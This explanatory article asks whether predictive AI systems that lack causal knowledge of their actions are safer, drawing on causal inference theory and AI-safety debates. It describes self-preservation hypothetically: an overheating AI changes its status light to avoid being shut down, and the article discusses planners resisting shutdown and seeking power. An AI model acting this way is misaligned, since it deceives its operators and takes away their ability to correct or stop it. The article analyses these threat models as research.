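# Does Lacking Knowledge of What Actions Cause Make Predictive AI Systems Safer?

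## How does predicting what follows an action differ from knowing what the action does?

A predictor is an AI system that developers train only to estimate what comes next, or what is true, from a fixed body of data. Examples include a program that forecasts tomorrow's rain from past weather records and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the first stage of its training, when it learns to continue text. Some writers on AI safety argue that predictors are less dangerous than systems that learn by acting. They reason that a predictor has learned only from observation, so it does not know what its own actions would cause and cannot steer events towards a harmful end. Critics answer that a model can gain this knowledge in other ways. People have recorded what happened after they acted, software tools return results when a model calls them, and developers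 now go on to train language models on how well their outputs turn out.

The dispute depends on a distinction from statistics and the theory of causation. A system can perfectly predict what will follow when it observes someone taking an action, yet be wrong about what would follow if it took the action itself. People often confuse this kind of ignorance with two other conditions. A system may contain nothing that marks its own outputs as actions, and it may have no preferences about what those outputs cause.

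### Predictors, agents and plans

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x1 to xt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | x1, …, xt)

During training, developers run the model on existing human-written passages, check the probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjust its parameters slightly to raise that probability. The usual penalty is the log-loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. A language model that has had only this training is a base model. To produce text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that, for pure prediction, conditioning a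 correct probability model on the past is optimal on average under the log-loss and works under very broad conditions.

An agent is a system whose outputs take effect as actions and whose next inputs depend on those actions. A robot arm with a camera is an agent. A language model becomes one when software runs the commands it writes and pastes the results back into its input. Many agents plan, meaning they compare possible actions by their predicted results and choose among them to reach a goal. To make these predictions, they need a world model, which is whatever in a system lets it predict how its surroundings will change. A plan can only be as good as these predictions, and there are two different kinds of prediction about an action.

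### Watching an action and imposing it

If A is an action and Y is an outcome, P(Y | A) is the probability of Y when an observer merely sees A happen, while P(Y | do(A)) is the probability of Y when someone imposes A from outside. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The operation do(A) disconnects A from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The probabilities of the outcomes under do(A) make up the interventional distribution.

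Suppose half of all days in some town are sunny. People wear shorts on 90% of sunny days and on 10% of other days. They buy ice cream on 80% of sunny days and on 10% of other days. Wearing shorts has no effect on anyone's appetite for ice cream. A system records when people wear shorts and when they buy ice cream, but not the weather.

Shorts are a good sign of sun. Days that are sunny and have shorts make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all days, and dull days with shorts make up 0.05, so nine in ten shorts days are sunny. By the same arithmetic, one in ten of the days without shorts is sunny. The system will therefore find:

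P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

P(ice cream | no shorts) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

Now let someone hand out shorts and make everybody wear them every day. The sun still shines on half the days:

P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

If the same person bans shorts instead, the answer is again 0.45.

The forecasts of 0.73 and 0.17 are correct, and nobody who sees only clothes could make better ones. An ice-cream seller who checks what people are wearing before deciding how much to stock can rely on them. But a planner trying to sell more ice cream would subtract one from the other and expect a gain of 0.56 from putting people in shorts, when doing so would produce no gain.

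Sun is the confounder here: a cause, often hidden, that affects both the action and the outcome and so makes them go together. If the weather is on record, one can correct for it. With z ranging over the values of the confounder (sunny or dull), the two quantities are:

P(Y | A) = Σ_z P(Y | A, z) × P(z | A)

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ_z P(Y | A, z) × P(z)

The second line is the adjustment formula. It averages over the weather on all days, while plain conditioning averages over the weather on days when people chose shorts. The formula is valid only if z comes before the action. Ortega and colleagues stress that nobody can work out the effect of an intervention without knowing the causal structure. For example, if shorts made the sun shine, all the town's records could stay the same, but the right answer for do(shorts) would be 0.73.

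World models can go wrong in the same way. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a toy shop whose manager decides each day whether to restock. A planner's world model of the shop is a table that gives the probability of each stock level tomorrow for each stock level and decision today. Unrecorded operating errors, which are very common, affect both the manager's decision and the next day's stock. If someone fills in the table by watching the manager, it will show a 0.1 probability that an empty shop is full the day after the manager orders nothing. If they impose the decision to order nothing instead, the probability will be 0.82. Both tables have the same rows and columns, so a planner can't tell from the format which one it has.

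Confounding can also make a harmful action look helpful. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug raises their survival rate from 70% to 100% and cuts everyone else's from 30% to zero. Doctors give it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have in this population. Of the patients who get the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not, an apparent gain of 42 percentage points. Yet 25% of all patients would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40% if no one were, so giving it to everyone would lower survival by 15 points.

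The doctors in this story were right to give the drug mostly to the people it helps, and their success rate reflects what they knew about their patients. A system can learn from their records that patients on this drug do well without learning what the doctors knew, and it will harm patients if it starts prescribing on that basis.

### Pearl's three levels and the causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. Association covers what one can infer from seeing something, such as how likely someone is to buy ice cream on a day they wear shorts. Intervention covers what would happen if someone did something. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened had things gone differently, given what did happen, such as whether someone who wore shorts and bought ice cream today would have bought it if they had worn trousers. A short note, *The Three Layer Causal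 Hierarchy*, uses shop data to illustrate the difference between association and intervention. Sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but they are not enough to work out what would happen if the shop doubled the price, because customers may behave differently under the new price than they ever did before.

Counterfactuals are harder still, since even an experiment can't settle them. In the drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues calculate that about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they received the drug. No trial could produce this figure, because a trial can't show what would have happened to those same patients with treatment. The researchers can calculate it only because they specified every mechanism in the example themselves.

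Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below it, but the reverse does not hold, which is why Pearl (2018) argued that learning systems that work by association alone cannot do several tasks. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues makes this ordering precise for structural causal models. Such a model has observable variables, background variables that represent everything outside the model, a function for each observable variable that sets its value from some of the other variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The town with the shorts is a small example of such a model. Anyone who has the complete model can compute answers at all three levels, so the question is what someone can work out with only the answers from a lower level.

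Two models agree at a level if they give the same answer to every question at that level. For a given true model, a level *collapses* into a lower one if every model that agrees with the truth at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher. The theorem covers all structural causal models without causal loops over the same finite set of observable variables, each of which has finitely many values. It states that the models in which any level collapses form a set of measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of being one in which a level collapses, although such models do exist. The result for the step from association to intervention is stronger and has no exceptions. Whatever the true model is, some other model matches all its observational probabilities but gives a different answer to at least one question about an intervention.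 Without further assumptions, observational data therefore do not determine what actions do.

We can easily build such a pair of models from the shorts example. Suppose that in a second town weather plays no part and wearing shorts causes a craving for ice cream, so people buy it on 73% of the days they wear shorts and 17% of the days they don't. If shorts are equally common in both towns, the records of shorts and ice cream match exactly, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish the towns. But putting people in shorts raises their chance of buying ice cream by 56 percentage points in the second town and has no effect in the first.

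A missing correlation doesn't show that an action has no effect, either. Bareinboim and colleagues give a case in which half the patients are treated, and half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover. In one model that fits this record, the treatment does nothing, but in another that fits it equally well, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters.

The theorem still allows us to learn something about an action's effects from observation. In the original town, people wear shorts on half the days anyway. Imposing shorts changes nothing on those days, so the 36.5% of all days that already have both shorts and ice cream stay as they are. For the other half of the days, the record gives no information on what would have happened with shorts, and the answer could be anything from "never ice cream" to "always". P(ice cream | do(shorts)) must therefore lie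 between 0.365 and 0.865, and P(ice cream | do(no shorts)), by the same reasoning, between 0.085 and 0.585. The effect of shorts on the probability of ice cream could be anything from −0.22 to +0.78. Without the data, it could have been anything from −1 to +1, so observation halves the range but doesn't settle whether shorts make ice cream more or less likely.

Two later results bear on how seriously to take "almost always", since a set can have measure zero and still contain the cases one cares about. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version using a topological notion of smallness, in which causal inference without assumptions again works only in a negligible ("meager") set of models. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proves that, in a family of models built for the purpose, a short, fixed description answers every observational question,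 but the description needed for interventional questions grows with the square of the system's size, even for someone with infinite observational data. This is a worst case, and it does not show that ordinary systems are anywhere near it.

Causal assumptions can close the gap between predicting what follows an action and knowing what the action does. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) include the need for such assumptions in their description of the field in *Causal Inference*. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result, and much of their work is about which assumptions suffice. These assumptions usually take the form of a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. If the diagram is right and there are no hidden confounders, observational data determine the effect of every intervention. If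 there are hidden confounders, the data determine only some effects. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, two models share the same diagram and the same observational probabilities, but the outcome follows the imposed action with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. As Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, a correct causal diagram without the observational probabilities also fails to determine what an intervention would do.

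### When the two quantities agree

P(Y | A) and P(Y | do(A)) are often the same number. This happens when no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, provided that the outcome doesn't itself cause the action. It also happens when someone randomises the action. If a coin flip decides who wears shorts, the weather doesn't affect the choice, so days with shorts and days without are equally likely to be sunny. Drug trials rely on this, as do experiments in which internet companies show different versions of a page to different users. The two also agree, case by case, when the data include all the causes that the action and the outcome share. On a day known to be sunny, the chance of ice cream is 0.8 with or without shorts, whether or not the wearer chose what to wear.

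A false gain can be smaller than the 0.56 in the example, all the way down to zero. It equals 0.7 (the difference sun makes to ice cream) times the difference in how often shorts days and other days are sunny. If people wore shorts on 60% of sunny days and 40% of dull ones, the false gain would shrink to 0.14. Partial information about the confounder also reduces it. If people kept their original habits but the system took into account a weather report that is right nine times in ten, whatever people wear, the false gain would be 0.34. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about sequence models, the class of predictors that includes language models. They note that in some domains the observations are so rich that they implicitly reveal the hidden factor, which makes the problem much less serious.

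It is therefore useful to ask how much a predictor's training data reveal about why people acted as they did, and how many of the recorded actions occurred independently of the outcome's other causes. Data on such independent actions provide what can be called *interventional grounding*, which is knowledge of what happens when someone takes an action, gained from data in which the choice of action did not depend on the hidden causes of the outcome.

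Data can record an intervention that the learner did not make. Data are passive if the learner did not produce them by acting, and observational if nobody set the action independently of the outcome's other causes. A published drug trial is passive data for everyone who reads it, but it still records an intervention. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the text on which language models train.

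## Why might a system without this knowledge be safer?

A planner that mistakes a correlation for an effect will choose actions that don't work, which could protect people if its goal is harmful. Suppose an AI system in a data centre is overheating and aims to keep itself running. In its records, operators shut down 2% of the machines with a green status light and 40% of those with a red one, so it turns its own red light green. But overheating causes both the red lights and the shutdowns. Operators read the temperature directly, so they switch the system off anyway. The system's forecasts based on the lights were accurate, but its plan failed because changing the light doesn't cool the machine.

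### The argument in four steps

The safety argument extends this reasoning to predictors in general:

1. An AI system's misbehaviour becomes catastrophic only if the system plans.
2. To plan successfully, a system needs a world model that correctly represents what its actions would bring about.
3. Predictors lack such a model, because they have learned only from passive data.
4. Therefore, predictors cannot plan catastrophes.

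Few writers state this argument in full, and its four steps combine claims that different people have made for different purposes. People who think predictors are safer more often argue that predictors lack goals. People usually say that predictors don't know what actions do when explaining why predictors aren't more capable.

The conclusion follows only if the predictor doesn't know the effects of the actions needed to cause a catastrophe. It could be wrong about status lights and right about how to break into a computer network. Observation gives the right answer wherever no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, so a predictor's ignorance is likely to vary between domains. The third premise therefore has to hold in every dangerous domain. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the predictor as its developers first trained it, and they may later connect it to tools or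 train it further.

### Carlsmith's definition of planning

Work on systems that do more than predict supports the first two premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. He defines agentic planning as using a world model to form plans that serve some objective, and then carrying them out. The model represents which outcomes actions cause, and the system selects the actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives.

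The clause about causal relationships supports the second premise, since a table of what tends to accompany each action doesn't represent what the action causes. But the definition doesn't require the causal model to be correct, so the system that turned its light green was planning in Carlsmith's sense, even though it had a false belief about what the light does. Accuracy is part of a further property he calls strategic awareness, which a planner has if its models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the world. Such a planner could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it resisted being switched off.

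The second premise has to concern successful planning, because ignorance of effects may make a system's harmful plans fail but doesn't stop the system from making them. Carlsmith defines the systems that worry him, but his definition doesn't prove that no other kind of system could steer events. It allows any algorithm, as long as the system does something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. Several theorems address the separate question of whether competent behaviour requires a causal model.

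The way people use a language model doesn't exclude it from the definition either. A system may count as a planner even if it can only answer questions or learns nothing while running. Carlsmith thinks that a system like GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do something like agentic planning as it generates text, and that people might not be able to tell from its outputs whether it does. However, writing an excellent business plan because the prompt calls for one doesn't make a model a planner unless it selects its words to promote an objective of its own.

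Carlsmith's reason for focusing on planners also lends some support to the first premise. He points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system that doesn't seek power may do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people step in. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain such a system before the harm became an existential catastrophe. This is a weaker claim than the first premise, because harm that is easier to contain can still be very large. It also covers only unintended behaviour, so it leaves out people who use a predictor to do harm on purpose.

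### Three properties that could make a system safer

The safety argument relies on the system not knowing what actions cause. A system might also be safer because it doesn't know that its own outputs are actions, or because it has no preferences about their effects. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A shop owner lets a program place orders and gives it the goal of making a profit. The program tracks which orders are its own. It learned about restocking by observing a manager whose decisions depended on operating errors that nobody recorded, so its estimates of what an order does are wrong. It has a goal and can identify its own actions, but it lacks accurate knowledge of their effects.

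A system can have a goal and a model of what actions cause without representing the fact that its own outputs are actions. For example, a program at a waterworks might learn from randomised trials how each dose of chlorine affects the water, and pick the doses that will keep the town's supply clean. Engineers run it in a test mode that only writes the doses to a log, and then someone connects the log to the pumps. The program's outputs now control the pumps, but nothing in the program represents that fact.

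A system can predict the effects of its own actions without preferring any outcome. For example, a traffic model estimates how long journeys will take if it announces a road closure and how long they will take if it doesn't, allowing for drivers who would change their route on hearing the announcement. It gives both figures to the road authority, which decides what to do. The model represents its own announcement as an action, but it has no preference for shorter journeys. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* makes the general point that some systems could supply useful plans for a user's goals without having goals of their own in any meaningful sense.

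Each of these protections can fail. A system may learn what actions cause by reading the results of a trial or running an experiment. It can also learn from one sentence in a prompt that software will carry out its outputs. This is a problem for the self-unaware oracle, a proposed question-answering system that would not represent its own answers as events in the world. A system without a stake in results may acquire one when a user gives it a goal or a developer trains it to achieve a goal.

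A system that knows a great deal can also be safer if it has no stake in what happens. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss how people could safely use powerful predictors by choosing carefully what to have them predict. They assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and doesn't choose early outputs to make later predictions easier, so they imagine it would not "turn the world into a supercomputer" to predict better. A myopic predictor might know exactly how to build such a computer, so its safety in this respect doesn't depend on ignorance. The paper treats the chance of getting a myopic model as a separate question, and its abstract warns of "potentially fatal safety problems" with the approach. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would understand the world but have no goals in it, also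 relies on having no stake.

### Sutton and Lang on what predictors lack

The third premise, that predictors lack a model of what actions cause, has prominent supporters, but they present it as a claim about capability. One is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that a world model would let a system predict what would happen. In his view, language models only mimic people, who have world models, and so can only predict what a person would say.

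Patel objected that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next and get a prediction. Sutton answered that the model will respond to the question but won't be surprised if something else happens, because the unexpected outcome won't change it. Patel then asked whether next-token prediction already involves predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, so it is the model's action, not the world's response to it.

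Sutton makes two complaints here, and only one supports the third premise. One is that training teaches a model what people say and never what follows from its own words. If so, the model may lack knowledge of effects, as the premise requires. The other is that the model doesn't learn from surprises while in use. Such a model could still have a correct world model from earlier training and plan with it until the world changed.

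He also made an exception for mathematics. He said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is more like standard planning, and that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas the consequences of actions in the empirical world have to be learned. If he is right, a language model might already plan well wherever fixed rules determine what each step leads to.

Sutton also argued that language models have no goals, because predicting tokens doesn't influence those tokens. If he is right on both counts, language models lack both knowledge of what their actions cause and a stake in the results. In these exchanges, however, he treated both as defects and drew no conclusion about safety. He argued that systems without goals are "starting in the wrong place", and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models represent roughly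 a quarter of intelligence.

Patel gave a fuller reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He accepted that developers don't specifically train language models to model how their actions will affect the world. But he thinks the models have clearly developed a deep representation of the world, and that people who refuse to call it a world model are defining the term by how they believe one must be built. He also said that current models undergo a lot of reinforcement learning against "ground truth", such as whether they solve an olympiad problem or produce a working application. In his view, imitating people gives a model the starting point it needs to learn from such results.

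His evidence for the deep representation is that language models teach him about biology, history and AI flexibly and coherently. A model could do this and still confuse P(Y | A) with P(Y | do(A)), because teaching biology well might never require predicting the effect of an untried intervention. The olympiad results fall within the exception Sutton had already made. Working applications are better evidence against the third premise, because running a program tests whether it works, but they come from models that are no longer pure predictors.

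In *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, Leon Lang argues that a language model learns to predict a static dataset but later has to interact with users and the world. To do this well, it must model what causal inference writes as P(X | do(A)), but static data give it only P(X | Y). This contrast is too sharp, because a static dataset can include the results of randomised trials. Lang offers the idea tentatively and says that a brief conversation could change his mind. He expects AI to make further progress if companies work out how to train models to predict what they observe during ongoing interaction. If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to supply the knowledge whose absence is supposed to keep predictors safe.

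One reader who replied to Lang suggested that most safety challenges properly arise only when a system models itself as distinct from its environment, and that language models do not yet do this. This suggestion concerns whether a system knows that its outputs are actions. A system could lack that knowledge and still know a great deal about the effects of other people's actions.

### Language models as simulators

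A pseudonymous AI researcher proposed in 2022 thinking of language models as simulators. On this view, a base model is a rule for continuing text, more like the laws of physics than like a creature governed by them. When software applies the rule repeatedly, the resulting text may contain a character with a goal, several characters with opposing goals, or no characters. The researcher calls these characters and other simulated things simulacra. A good predictor can simulate agents with any objective, and they can be as competent as the predictor's power allows. For example, if a prompt describes a smuggler who has to get radioactive material across several borders, the model may continue with the smuggler's plans for contacts, bribes and visas.

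The researcher argues that next-token training on existing passages gives a model no incentive to make future text more predictable or to resist being shut down, as an agent that wanted to predict well might do. During this training, the model never generates text that then becomes its input, so nothing a prediction might cause can affect its score. The researcher adds that the argument holds only if training has really produced a model aimed at prediction and not one with some other preference.

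One critic correctly objected that training doesn't treat each token separately, because the adjustments that improve a later prediction also change the model's internal computations earlier in the passage. But this doesn't reward the model for influencing the text, since the passage stays the same whatever the model predicts.

The researcher says that prediction rewards a model for learning how the world works, and that simulated characters can plan and test hypotheses. The researcher also repeats another writer's warning that a model's outputs can have the same effects as those of an agent that kills people, even if the model does not care about consequences. The researcher does not claim that simulators are ignorant of consequences or that they are safe.

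The simulator view also makes the third premise harder to test. The researcher lists "Can GPT distinguish correlation and causality?" among the questions that are ambiguous until one says whether they are about the simulator or a simulacrum. The same model might write as a careful epidemiologist who corrects for a confounder or as a columnist who overlooks it. A failed test with one prompt would show only that one character got the answer wrong, and another prompt might produce a character who gets it right.

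### Which premise each reply attacks

*Language models are not inherently safe* disputes the first premise, that misbehaviour becomes catastrophic only if the system plans. It argues that the danger lies in the computation a model performs, whether the model is "taking actions" or "just" predicting the next token. It accepts that some training methods are more likely than others to produce dangerous computations, so a defender could still argue that training on prediction alone lowers the risk. Critics also dispute the first premise by pointing to accidents, or to people who carry out a harmful plan that a model only wrote down.

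Someone who thinks imitation is enough for competent action would dispute the second premise, that successful planning needs a correct model of effects. A system that copies an expert burglar move for move may open a safe without representing why any of the moves work. But the copied moves may fail on an unfamiliar kind of safe.

The replies about text, tools and reinforcement learning are all objections to the third premise. If a model can learn what actions cause from text written by people who acted, the premise is false even of pure predictors. The replies about tools and reinforcement learning could succeed even if the premise is true of pure predictors, because a model that sees the results of its tool calls, or that developers have trained on outcomes, can learn from more than passive data.

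## Does competent planning require a causal model?

The safety argument assumes that a system can't plan successfully without a correct model of what its actions would bring about. Researchers have long disagreed about this. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, meaning that a system could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, with no internal model of how its surroundings work. Others often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it. But Richens and Everitt point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that always does the same thing could meet that condition.

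Since 2024, researchers have proved stronger results with a different approach. They assume only that an agent does well across a wide range of conditions or goals, and show how an outsider could work out causal facts about the world from the agent's choices. So the agent must contain that information in some form, however its developers built or trained it.

### Doing well when conditions change

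Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision. A set of variables describes its environment, and a causal diagram shows which variables directly affect which others and with what probabilities. The agent sees some of the variables, makes its decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its *regret* is the average utility the best possible policy would receive minus the average utility the agent receives, so an optimal agent has zero regret.

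The environment then changes. A local intervention alters one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. It might fix the variable at some value, add a constant to it or swap "yes" for "no". A mixture is a random choice among several such interventions, with known probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force but can't practise under the new conditions. To count as robust, it must keep its regret low under every such mixture.

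Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of this kind, an optimal agent's decisions under all these changes determine the causal diagram and its probabilities. This covers every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly, including those the agent never sees. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

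The two towns with identical records of shorts and ice cream show why good decisions require causal knowledge. In the first town, sun makes people wear shorts and buy ice cream, while in the second, wearing shorts makes people crave ice cream. Suppose a stallholder sees what her only customer is wearing and decides whether to open. She earns 1 if the customer buys, loses 1 if not, and earns 0 if she stays shut. In both towns, a customer in shorts buys with probability 0.73, so opening is worth 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 on average.

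Now someone makes everybody wear shorts. In the second town, opening is still worth 0.46. In the first, the chance of a sale falls to 0.45, so opening loses 0.10 on average and the stallholder should stay shut. If she opens anyway, her regret is 0.10. She can't tell from the old records which town she is in, but she needs to know that to do well in both.

Her choices can also reveal the exact probability. Suppose that everyone in the first town still has to wear shorts, but with probability 1 − q a promotion also makes the customer certain to buy. The stallholder knows q but not whether the promotion is running that day. Opening is now worth:

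−0.10 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 1.1q

She should open if q is below 10/11 and stay shut if it is above. An observer who knows her payoffs and finds that she switches at 10/11 can calculate the −0.10 and, from it, the 0.45 chance of a sale under imposed shorts. The proof uses mixtures this way to recover probabilities one by one until they determine the whole diagram.

Real agents aren't optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version of their result for agents with some regret. When the regret is small compared with the best achievable utility, the error in the recovered probabilities grows at most linearly with the regret. The recovered diagram may omit weak causal links.

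They also prove a converse, that anyone with the correct causal model, including all common causes, can work out an optimal policy for any utility that depends on the decision and the model's variables, under any of these changes and many others. If the model is slightly wrong, the resulting policy's regret grows in proportion to the error. A model learned for one purpose would therefore serve others. A health official who wanted people to eat less ice cream could use the stallholder's model as well as the stallholder could.

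This gives some support to the view that predictors are safer. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observational records alone don't determine what interventions do. Richens and Everitt note that no training method can produce a robust agent if the training data don't determine the causal model. They describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment by making random decisions, so doing well requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system would need the same knowledge, which it couldn't get from records that fit several different causal models.

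However, the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment variables on which the utility depends. The stallholder's choice to open, for example, doesn't change the weather or the customer's appetite. Most planning does involve such effects, because the planner acts to change the situation it will face next. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to these cases, since they use the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, establishes the result "even under mediation", meaning when decisions affect utility through the environment.

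### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), deals directly with agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. At each step, the agent sees the current state and picks an action, which together determine the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities stay the same over time. A world model here is a table that estimates them for every state and action.

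The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. The goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to weigh the chance that the repair will work against the chance of finding an engineer.

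The theorem assumes that the agent has a failure rate of at most δ, measured against the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, an outsider can extract an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices whose error satisfies:

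|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. The recovery procedure offers the agent a series of either-or goals:

1. Pick a state, an action and a next state whose probability is to be estimated. Pick a second action to serve as a signal, and a number of attempts.
2. Give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can start with the first action and then make all the attempts, with the chosen outcome following at most k times. Or it can start with the second action and make the same attempts, with the outcome following more than k times.
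3. Record the agent's first action, which shows which of the two it has chosen.
4. Raise k until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k".
5. Subtract one half from the value of k at the switch and divide by the number of attempts.
6. Repeat for every combination of state, action and next state.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7, and the goals involve ten pulls. The probabilities near the switch are:

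| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

An optimal agent switches at 7, so the procedure gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. To prove the general bound, Richens and colleagues use the simpler estimate 7/10, which happens to be exactly right here. Ten attempts can't determine the probability more precisely, because an optimal agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, for which the theorem's error bound is 0.14. With 1,000 attempts, the bound falls to 0.014.

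The method works because the agent can't influence the score once it has chosen. It has to keep returning to the lever and pulling it, and it can't control whether the gate opens. The better choice depends only on the probability that the procedure is meant to find.

An imperfect agent's choices reveal nearly as much. In the lever example, any agent with a failure rate below 0.38 would still switch at 7, and one with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Even if an agent achieved its goals only a tenth as often as the best agent would, its choices on goals with 1,000 attempts would reveal the probability to within 0.05. To do even this well on long goals, an agent needs fairly accurate beliefs about the odds, because small errors add up over many attempts.

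In the toy shop with the restocking manager, an empty shop has a 0.1 chance of being full the day after an order of nothing if we only watch the manager, but a 0.82 chance if we impose the decision. Suppose an agent plans with the observational table, and the shop's hidden errors are independent from day to day. Offered "at most 5 of 10" or "more than 5 of 10", the agent will choose "at most 5" and succeed about 2% of the time, while the other choice would have succeeded 98% of the time. The recovery procedure would find the agent switching at 1, which reflects its false belief and not the shop. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure recovers an agent's own beliefs if one assumes that the agent acts consistently on them.

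They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, then questioned them about goals with maximum depths from 10 to 600. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Yet the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.17 with the least training and the shallowest goals to 0.03 with the most training and the deepest. The errors shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its conditions.

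This is good evidence that the procedure works even for agents that are only competent on average. It is weaker evidence that competent agents in general develop world models, because Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The agents were also trained on data from random actions, so they had interventional data from the start.

### What a competent agent can do without

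Some events are so rare that an agent doesn't need to know about them. If the gate opened on only 1% of pulls, goals with ten attempts would allow an error of 0.03, three times the true probability. An agent could treat the gate opening as impossible and still do well on all these goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or high failure rates need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions.

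An agent can know even less if its goals must all come true immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues call such an agent *myopic* and prove that, even if it is optimal, an observer can't use its choices to put limits on any transition probability. If one lever opens a gate with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, an agent that has to open the gate only needs to pull the first. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about them.

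This exception is limited. A myopic agent still has to know which action is best, and confounding can make it choose the wrong one, as in the drug example. The exception also gives little protection against catastrophic plans, which would presumably take many steps. And this myopia differs from the kind that Hubinger and colleagues want in a predictor. A predictor with their kind of myopia can still have detailed knowledge of what happens over many steps.

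The other limit concerns variables that belong to the same state. In a sealed chamber with a pump and a gauge, for example, each state might record the air pressure and the gauge reading at one moment. The table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each pair of values after the agent runs the pump. It generally doesn't show whether the pressure moves the gauge or the reverse, because almost any such table is compatible with both. An agent that can only run the pump doesn't need to know, since it can reach any achievable combination by planning with the table.

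But if someone jams the gauge, the agent needs to know that the pressure will keep changing even though the reading doesn't. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals in the same environment. A system could therefore be an excellent planner under familiar conditions and still misunderstand how parts of its world affect one another.

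### Randomness and missing information

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never randomises and always sees the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the theorem still holds if the failure rate is below one half, but with a worse error bound. An agent with a failure rate of one half could flip a fair coin on every either-or goal, so its choices would reveal nothing.

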